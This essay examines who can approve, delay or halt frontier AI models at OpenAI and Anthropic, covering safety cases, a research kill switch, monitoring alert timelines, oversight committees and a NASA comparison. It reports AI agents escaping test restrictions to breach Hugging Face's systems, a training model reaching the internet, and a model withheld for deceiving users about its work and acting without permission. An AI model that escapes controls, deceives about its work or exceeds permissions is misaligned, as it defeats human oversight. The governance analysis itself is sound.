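The officer's formal power to withhold approval is more useful when backed by a rule that requires them to use it, since the rule gives some protection against pressure from colleagues. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models whose abilities outran its power to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. This argument about competition is serious,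 but an officer who wants to stop a training run now has to persuade colleagues that stopping is wise, where before it might have been enough to show that the policy required it.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a separate compliance framework for California's law, which it published in December 2025.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't approve, delay or stop a model themselves. They have no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of its board. If they thought Anthropic was releasing models recklessly, they could choose directors who would restrain or replace the chief executive, but this would take months and a release may be days away.

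The trust also has some access to information. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share a decision to deploy a model, and the reports behind it, with the board and the trust before going ahead. The board also had to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees can object when consulted, and directors who owe their seats to the trust have some reason to listen, but the board doesn't have to agree. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This protects investors if the experiment goes badly, and it limits the trustees' leverage.

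### Who decides on training and use by staff?

A model can do harm before any customer has access to it, so rules that apply only at release can come too late. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents bypassed the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties some safeguards to a model's capability level. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model that reaches Critical in any category needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The framework does not give anyone a separate power to order the halt, so the general rule applies and the chief executive or a designee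 decides.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally, the documentation should be a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

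*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the approval process. After the training team writes its safety case, someone else writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the case and independently assessing the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The executive responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

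This is much stronger than the arrangement for releases, where the safety experts can only advise. OpenAI's wording seems to imply that the run can't start until all of the leaders have approved it. If so, the arrangement is better described as shared authority than as a veto.

However, OpenAI presents these as early guidelines that it is still putting into practice, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the company expects to adjust them. The reviewers are also not very independent of one another. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that a reorganisation put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. The head of safety may therefore have to veto a run that her own boss supports. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the change by saying that safety work should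 influence models and launches earlier and more directly. The change may give safety staff better information, but it also makes it harder for them to say no.

All the reviewers identified in the reports are senior managers, and two of the three posts are in research. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to block a run does not rest with one level of management. The case for this is strongest when the whole management team is under pressure to launch, because managers will then tend to make the same mistakes. But giving many engineers a veto would produce many more false alarms.

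By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages: research, employee use and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before employee use is useful because employees can give a model access to far more than researchers can in a closed test. The Safety Advisory Group's role is now less clear. The 2025 framework has the group review every covered deployment, but under the new description, determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. The new wording could mean that the group reviews only difficult cases, or it could just be imprecise.

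Other companies have also begun to cover internal use. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a waiting period, which it calls experimental. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This allows time to find problems but does not by itself give anyone the power to extend the wait.

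### Who can give the halt order?

OpenAI's central halt system, Control Room, lets people and software stop a research job. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains, each job must register and obtain an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the job gets no more output. The stop takes effect within 35 seconds, and the delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

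The design cuts off a job's access to the model rather than relying on the job to shut itself down, so the job's own code may keep running. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access, as Raj (2026) notes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A job involving an AI agent also needs an approved safety case. The system covers research, and OpenAI has other ways to take down models that customers use.

It is unclear whether any researcher can stop any job or only their own, and who can authorise a restart. If a junior researcher can stop only her own jobs and notices something alarming in a colleague's experiment at two in the morning, she has to wake someone with the authority to stop it.

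The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order. Under rules OpenAI introduced in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. In the slowest case, the model could keep working for just over an hour after the system first detected a problem.

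An hour to respond would probably have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach in July. When OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a real case in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, a faster or more careful attacker could leave less time, and replaying a known incident is an easier test than detecting a new incident.

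The August rule rightly makes uncertainty reason enough to pause, so the teams don't have to show that the model is dangerous. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as applying to the teams together, so it is unclear whether one team can pause a run if the other two think the alert is false. Under the September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so an overseer's absence no longer allows the run to continue.

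The following table brings together OpenAI's rules for each kind of decision.

| Decision | Who approves | Who can stop it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a frontier training run | Senior leaders who review the safety case | Any one of those leaders | A run with an unanswered high-priority alert pauses |
| Letting staff use a model | A safety review, possibly with the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear, below the chief executive and the board | The model stays in research |
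| Releasing a model | The chief executive or a designee | The board | The model stays unreleased |
| Halting a research job | Nobody's approval needed, as far as is known | A researcher or a monitoring system | The job continues until an alert triggers a pause |

Halting one job does fairly little harm, so it is reasonable to let one person or program do it. But a system that stops experiments too often will annoy the researchers who depend on it, and OpenAI has not published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of the alerts were false. The monitoring also takes a lot of extra computing power, about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security.

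### Who made the decisions of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or withheld models in 2026, so someone inside each company was able to enforce a costly decision. Public accounts mostly attribute these decisions to the company as a whole.

The first was in July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it began to fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The paper attributes the decision only to "we". This is perhaps to be expected for an internal trial, but an outsider can't tell whether a safety team acted on its own or had to ask the chief executive.

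In August OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company wanted time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. An official told Axios that the White House learned of the delay because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

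This was the closest thing yet to a test of the Preparedness Framework's rule on Critical models, and the result is hard to interpret. The rule requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some training but continued with smaller runs. That may have been consistent with the rule, since the company had found only that the model *might* be Critical and was already strengthening its safeguards. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee would decide whether a partial pause was enough, probably on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but the accounts of the pause do not confirm that this happened.

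The September pause was broader. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that after the model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A duty researcher could have stopped the job that caused the trouble. But stopping everything else as well carried a competitive disadvantage, which OpenAI has acknowledged, and it would be surprising if anyone below the top of the company could make that decision. This is inferred from the size of the decision, not from a record of who made it.

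At about the same time, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as routine.

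Jain's role in explaining the decision suggests that her team's findings mattered, but it doesn't show that she could have blocked the release against Altman's wishes. Deceiving users about finished work is a serious product fault, but it falls short of the mass casualties and enormous losses that the Preparedness Framework covers, so OpenAI may have withheld the model through an ordinary product decision, outside the formal path. If so, the framework describes only some of the ways the company stops a model.

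Anthropic's decision is easier to connect to a person. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted more time for security and alignment, and stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. He may have decided alone, with the Responsible Scaling Officer or with the board. The outcome is the same in each case under a rule that requires two people to agree before training starts, because either can cause a delay.

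All of these decisions were to wait, and none shows who has the final say when a safety officer wants to stop and the chief executive wants to go ahead. The companies would also have had other reasons to wait. A model that deceives its users is bad for business, and thezvi observes that Anthropic's strong position at the time allowed it to hold models back.

### Orders from outside the company

People outside an AI company can also stop its models. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes how the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Engadget mentions that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after the government approved it. Florida's attorney general later asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails.

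The heads of the AI companies broadly accept that somebody outside the companies should have the power to block a model, but they disagree about who. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the companies and backed by the US government, with a majority of independent experts on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Amodei prefers a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, modeled on the one that regulates aviation.

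Under either plan, a company would use its framework only to decide whether it wanted to release a model. The choice of plan affects who could be held to account for a bad approval, since a legislature can question the head of an agency more easily than the board of a body the companies fund. It also affects how quickly an outsider could act. A review before release doesn't by itself help when a model escapes during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, or during training, as another did in September. For that, the outside body must also be able to see what happens during research and reach someone who can stop the test or training run.

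## What makes a veto work in practice?

A veto works only if its holder hears of a decision in time, understands it, gains nothing by letting it through, and knows which decisions the veto covers. The holder must also be able to use the veto without losing it or their position. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors who can halt a release, formally meets several of these conditions and has delayed models. It is much less clear whether the committee would learn of a danger that executives had decided to tolerate. NASA faced similar problems when it gave engineers an independent say over the space shuttle, and its longer record shows how such a power weakens over time.

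### What the written right leaves out

Suppose the bank's compliance officer can veto a new scoring model within five working days. If she hears about only half of the new versions in time, the share of unsafe ones that get through rises from 4% to 12% on the error rates used earlier. Hearing late is nearly as bad as not hearing at all, because once the bank has retrained its staff and switched off the old model, a veto does far more damage than it would have a month before, and she will want stronger evidence before using it. She needs to see test results while the model is still easy to change, and the five days shouldn't start until she has the complete file.

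The veto holder also has to judge what is in the file. Without staff of her own, she depends on a summary by the people who want her approval. She can still block models she doesn't understand, but she will then block many good ones, and her colleagues will soon look for ways around her.

How veto holders are paid affects their independence. A compliance officer whose bonus depends on the number of new loans may understand a fault and still let it through. But people with no stake in a product usually know less about it, so an independent veto holder needs stronger rights to information than an insider would.

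A veto can fail if the person it is meant to check decides what it covers. For example, if it covers only "major changes" and the head of lending decides what is major, he can avoid it by calling a new model a routine update or splitting the change into ten small ones. It would be safer to let the veto holder decide doubtful cases.

Finally, the veto holder needs protection. It is reasonable to let someone overrule her, since she can be wrong. But if the chief executive can do so privately and without consequences, her role is only advisory and her veto just delays the decision briefly. Requiring him to give the board written reasons would change that, and so would a rule that he can't reassign her during a dispute.

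### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI's board gained the right to reverse executives' release decisions in December 2023, The Straits Times reported. This allowed the new directors to overrule Sam Altman, whom the previous board had dismissed a month earlier. He had returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him had left.

When the committee began in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four original members (OpenAI, 2024). He left in September 2024, when the committee gained the authority to delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

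OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board". That could mean that either body could order a delay alone, or that the committee needed the board's agreement. On the second reading, the committee could still only recommend a delay, and Altman would have a vote on whether to accept it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware settled most of this in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Both attorneys general could review the plan because they supervise charities, and they obtained commitments about the committee in exchange for not objecting.

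Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds. This closes a gap, because the committee can now act when the Safety Advisory Group has wrongly placed a model below a threshold.

Under the memorandum, a contract between the company and the Foundation is also meant to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Like a required signature, this right should hold a model back even if the committee does nothing. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't check which decisions actually require the committee's approval.

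Several clauses protect the committee's independence. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. On safety and security, the committee's members and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

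The committee's power also has some protection. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. However, the notice requirement does not itself give the attorney general a right to refuse changes, and nothing in the memorandum stops the Foundation's board from replacing the committee's members.

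### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's own testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from its nonprofit origins. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, report that he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to the trial transcript, as quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's questions or requests for data before its final review had also held a model back on many other occasions. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

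This sworn testimony shows that the committee has acted, and his mention of a "final review" suggests that at least some models wait for it. But he was testifying about his own committee's work in a case against OpenAI, and the public still doesn't know which models he meant, how long they waited or what changed in the meantime.

The lack of pushback may mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays they could easily accept, such as another week of tests. A costly delay would be the real test of the veto, but no public evidence shows the committee insisting on one against the chief executive's wishes.

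The delays that questions cause may matter more than the two formal requests. A director who asks for missing data doesn't have to accuse anybody of recklessness, and the company has a reason to produce the data quickly. A count of formal vetoes would not include this influence.

### Who tells the committee?

In a September 2026 update to Not For Private Gain, two advocacy groups doubt that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the groups found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to give out grants.

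That is an absence of evidence, and the committee isn't cut off from experts. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and the company promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with its safety and security teams. But those people work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. Giving the committee two or three analysts of its own, with access to the raw test results, would probably do more to make it independent than another briefing from management.

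The committee may already have a way to get the resources it needs. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff because the company refused to provide them, the board has also failed to insist.

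That makes the overlap between the boards more serious. When Not For Private Gain published its update, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The campaign counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, was a founding member of the committee and runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a large OpenAI customer. The overlap has an advantage, since directors who sit on the company's board know its plans, and the law requires them to put the mission first on safety. But a director can sincerely believe that a quick release serves the mission, and people tend to believe this more easily when the release is also good for business.

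The scope of "safety and security" is also unclear. OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase, and Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee had a say in the company's contract with the Pentagon. Nor is it clear whether the committee can stop tests inside the company. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which ought to include such tests, but the only thing the memorandum expressly lets it halt is a release.

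The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows why this matters. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After a server crash on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The warnings reached people who could have recommended a stop, but they chose to carry on. Whether anybody told the committee is not public. If nobody did, the committee could not have used its veto when it would have helped most.

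Kolter's rights to information might not have helped him. He is entitled to whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and to anything else they receive about safety. If managers don't tell the directors about a problem, the memorandum gives him no separate right to be told. A better rule would require certain events to be reported straight to the committee, such as any breach of a test environment and any decision to resume testing after one. People who may already have misjudged a problem would then no longer decide whether to report it.

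### OpenAI's replies and later changes

OpenAI has answered these criticisms mostly by pointing to its structure and changing who serves in it. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence. After the July incident, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee its investigation. This is a natural job for a safety committee, but an awkward one, because the investigation needs to examine what the committee itself knew.

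The most substantial change came on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so two of the Foundation's directors now have no seat on it. The Foundation argued that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

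Christiano seems likely to use a veto against a dangerous model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. After putting that warning in writing, he would find it embarrassing to approve a dangerous model. He also knows enough to question the tests, which is just as important.

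Christiano's appointment doesn't answer every objection. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum that the agreement required, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. He also kept his government post, so the committee gained another part-time member. Adding an expert also doesn't help if the committee never receives the evidence it needs to examine.

OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes how four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations could become the committee's independent source of information if they report to it directly and not only to the managers whose work they assess.

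### What NASA did after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. NASA's safety staff attended the important meetings but rarely challenged the managers, and they depended on the shuttle programme for money. The programme also controlled waivers of its own requirements. It had granted more than 3,000 for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

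The investigators recommended an independent technical authority with broader powers than a simple veto over launches. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

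The cleverest part of this design is the engineer's control over waivers. Managers have to ask the engineer for an exception, so the engineer can object months before launch instead of having to stop thousands of people who are ready to go on launch day. The engineer also decides what counts as an anomaly, so a manager can no longer keep a problem outside the engineer's scope by calling it normal.

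NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to "warrant holders", named engineers responsible for a particular system or technical field. NASA soon replaced the warrants with a permanent line of engineering and safety officials, separate from the line of programme managers. If an official and a manager disagree, the dispute moves up both lines, if necessary to the administrator, who runs the agency. For risks to human life, the technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who would bear it must consent, and the manager must formally accept it.

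The arrangement has limits. NASA's project rules allow a manager to proceed at risk while a dispute is still open, as long as the next level up on both sides knows. The administrator can also overrule everyone, as Michael Griffin did in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its fuel tank. Griffin decided to launch, and the two men didn't appeal because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

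The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a bad decision can turn out well. But the system worked better than it had in 2003 in one respect. Two senior officials put their objection on the record, one identifiable person overruled them and gave his reasons, and everybody knew who would answer for a disaster. The system still failed as a veto, because the technical authority could force the administrator to decide but couldn't stop the launch.

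Later reviewers worried more about slow decay. In 2005, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated how the new authority might develop. In about three-quarters of their runs, it kept risk down for a long time. In the rest, it started well and then collapsed. As it lost influence, the work became less attractive to good engineers, and their absence reduced its influence further. The proportions mean little because they depended on the researchers' assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible for any safety post.

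NASA's separation of technical authority from schedule and budget also weakened over time. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials on the agency's new deep-space rocket and capsule programmes held both technical authority and programme responsibilities. They would sometimes have had to judge the safety of choices that affected their own costs and deadlines. The auditors recommended that NASA end these double roles. The Columbia investigators had warned against the same conflict in 2003.

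OpenAI's committee has more formal power than NASA's engineers because it can halt a release on its own authority. But NASA's engineers have full-time staff close to the work and a part in decisions long before launch, both of which the committee seems to lack. OpenAI could borrow NASA's waiver rule by requiring the committee's agreement whenever the company departs from its own safety framework. The comparison is limited because nobody yet has a standard for a model's honesty as reliable as NASA's standards for the strength of a bolt.

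### Does an unused veto prove anything?

A veto that nobody uses may be working very well. If teams know that the compliance officer will reject a poorly tested model, they will test it properly or never submit it. But there would also be no vetoes if she were approving everything without reading it.

The number of vetoes is informative only if there are enough decisions. Suppose one proposal in ten is unsafe, and an attentive veto holder blocks four in five of the unsafe ones and none of the safe ones. Each proposal then has an 8% chance of being vetoed. A bank that reviewed 40 new versions would have only about a 4% chance of seeing no vetoes, so a record of none would suggest that its proposals had improved or its reviewer was inattentive. A frontier developer with three big releases a year would see no vetoes in 78% of years, even if its committee was equally attentive and the veto didn't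 deter anyone from submitting unsafe proposals.

OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a veto power influenced a decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) does not mention the committee. Staff may have dropped the model because they expected the committee to object, or they might have dropped it even if the committee had never existed.

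Internal records could show which of these explanations apply. The most useful records would cover each proposal from its first draft, because deterrence happens before a proposal reaches the veto holder.

| Record | If the veto deters bad proposals | If its holder is passive |
|---|---|---|
| Early drafts and withdrawn proposals | Teams fix faults or give up because they expect an objection | Teams rarely mention the veto |
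| When the holder received the file and cleared it | Harder cases take longer | Clearance is quick whatever the case |
| The holder's questions | Some lead to new tests or safeguards | There are few, or the answers arrive after clearance |
| Faults found after approval | The file usually gave no sign of them | The file often contained the warning |
| Faults planted as a test | The holder objects | The holder approves |

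No single row is conclusive. A holder may clear a file quickly because she has followed the work for months, and teams may fix faults because they fear bad publicity or a lawsuit. Several rows that support the same conclusion would be much more convincing.

The table also leaves out a third possibility, that the veto deters people from submitting proposals without making the proposals safer. A team that fears the compliance officer may relabel its model as a minor update, or run it as an internal test that needs no approval. The early drafts would then show changes only in wording, not in the model. To catch this, an organisation needs to record who judged each decision to be outside the veto and why, and the veto holder must be able to read that record.

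## What goes wrong when the record of who holds authority is inaccurate?

Any of the records described so far, from a bank's register of overseers to a frontier developer's published framework, can be wrong about who holds authority. Such an error can last for years because colleagues usually work around it day to day. It causes harm when somebody has to stop a system quickly and the person listed can't do it, and again months later, when investigators try to find out who decided what.

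### Five kinds of wrong entry

The bank's register for its credit-scoring tool could name someone who lacks the listed power, such as a team leader whose account can't suspend the tool. It could omit the person who decides, perhaps a product manager who chooses which changes are big enough to need review. It could list an adviser as having a veto. It could name two people for one decision without specifying who acts, so each assumes the other will. Or it could be out of date because the person named has left or a reorganisation has moved the tool to another department.

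| Error | Before anything goes wrong | In an emergency | In a later inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named person lacks the power | Colleagues see no need for another safeguard | Staff lose time finding someone who can act | The inquiry starts with someone who could not have stopped the fault |
| The real decider is missing | Warnings and test results go to the wrong desk | Nobody calls the one person who could help | Investigators may never question the decider |
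| An advisory role appears as a veto | Directors rely on a safeguard they don't have | The adviser objects and the system keeps running | The adviser seems to have let the fault through |
| Each of two people thinks the other decides | Neither studies the file closely | Both wait | Each can honestly point to the other |
| The entry is stale | Reports and training go to someone who has moved on | Calls reach an empty desk or a closed account | Investigators must first work out who held the post that day |

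An entry that overstates control is usually worse than one that understates it, because people who believe in one safeguard put less effort into the others. Suppose the compliance officer can only advise on new scoring models, but the register lists her as holding a veto. With the error rates used earlier, the bank's directors would expect 4% of unsafe versions to get through. If the head of lending goes ahead whenever he is satisfied, whatever she advises, 20% will actually get through.

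A record that wrongly lists someone as holding a veto can give her real authority for a while. If everyone at the bank believes she can block a new version, her objection will block it, even though she has no formal right to do so. That lasts until a colleague facing a deadline that would be expensive to miss reads the committee's rules. The bank then discovers the error during a dispute, when it most needs the veto.

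Stale entries are the easiest errors to predict. Suppose one holder in five leaves or changes jobs each year, and the bank updates its register once a year. Just before each update, a fifth of the entries with a single holder are wrong. At least one person has gone in 36% of the entries where two people must agree, while both have gone in only 4% of those where either can act alone. These figures assume that people leave independently, but a reorganisation can move a whole team at once, so a deputy from a different department is safer than one from the same team.

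### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI and Microsoft used to have a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. In 2023 OpenAI's executives disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, needed the board's review, and years later their disagreement became evidence in court.

The most direct account comes from Mira Murati's sworn video testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati described Altman telling her, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

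Earlier reporting identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Windows Central, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack channel, in which Altman indicated that the lawyers had said the model didn't need the joint board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed that. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and the company's chief scientist, also covered the episode in memos about Altman. According to Gizmodo's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, Murati asked the general counsel about it, and he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

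Altman denies being dishonest in general, but he appears not to have answered this particular claim in public. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him in court whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so", according to DW. OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of his AI company, Bloomberg Government reports in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

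Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss than Musk's. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. But she has since co-founded an AI company, so she isn't neutral either.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Molo contended that Altman released it without one, according to Piedmont Exedra. A governance expert, whose job was to assume that Molo's facts were true, told the court that a board could not accept such conduct. Murati's reported testimony is about what Altman told her, not what the joint board then did. The trial didn't settle the point. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but those claims concerned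 OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't establish who was right about the lawyer's advice.

Altman may have misunderstood a conversation with the general counsel, and the counsel's reported reply is consistent with that. Murati evidently thought otherwise, but she was giving her opinion of Altman's honesty. Even the blogger thezvi, a severe critic, separates the two issues in *OpenAI #12*, calling the decision to skip the board "not crazy" and the alleged misreporting of the lawyer's view "highly unacceptable".

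A written exemption would have prevented most of this argument. Nobody seems to doubt that the joint board existed or that it reviewed models. The dispute is about who could decide that a model didn't need the board's review, and it depends on what people remember telling one another. If an exemption had been valid only when the general counsel signed it, Murati could have asked for the document, and an honest misunderstanding would have come to light the same day. Without that requirement, she had to ask him directly, which revealed the discrepancy.

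Former directors also described inaccurate reports of safety approvals. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also hadn't told the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Gizmodo reported that the missing approvals were discovered when a board member asked for the paperwork. A director who relies on a spoken assurance of approval can't tell whether the approval covered something else or never happened.

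### OpenAI's outdated framework

In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring that gave the Safety and Security Committee its present powers. The framework therefore omits the committee's right to require safeguards, up to and including halting a release. It also does not reflect that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a separate corporation, and that the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board.

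OpenAI had promised in the framework to review it at least once a year and update it if necessary. By the time of the criticism, the framework was 17 months old. The campaigners were more worried that it lacked detailed safeguards for the most dangerous models, those at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had left these out on the understanding that it would add them before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without having done so. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising its safeguards when it should have been applying existing standards.

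OpenAI had already announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, citing the Hugging Face breach and its preliminary finding about Astra. The critics give OpenAI some credit for this but object that it came after a serious incident. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and the revised framework had still not appeared when the critics published.

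The missing paragraph on the committee may have done no harm. The framework does include the board's right to reverse the chief executive's decisions, and the agreement with California's attorney general is public, so someone patient can read the two together. No public evidence shows that anybody at OpenAI misunderstood the committee's role because of the omission.

An employee with an urgent concern may rely on the framework alone. An engineer who thought the Safety Advisory Group had wrongly placed a model below a threshold would not learn from it that the committee can halt the release anyway, which is the power that matters most in her case. A revised framework should state that power and explain how staff can reach the committee.

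### When is a wrong record illegal?

An honest mistake in an internal register is rarely an offence in itself, but the legal risk grows when an organisation repeats it to the public or a regulator.

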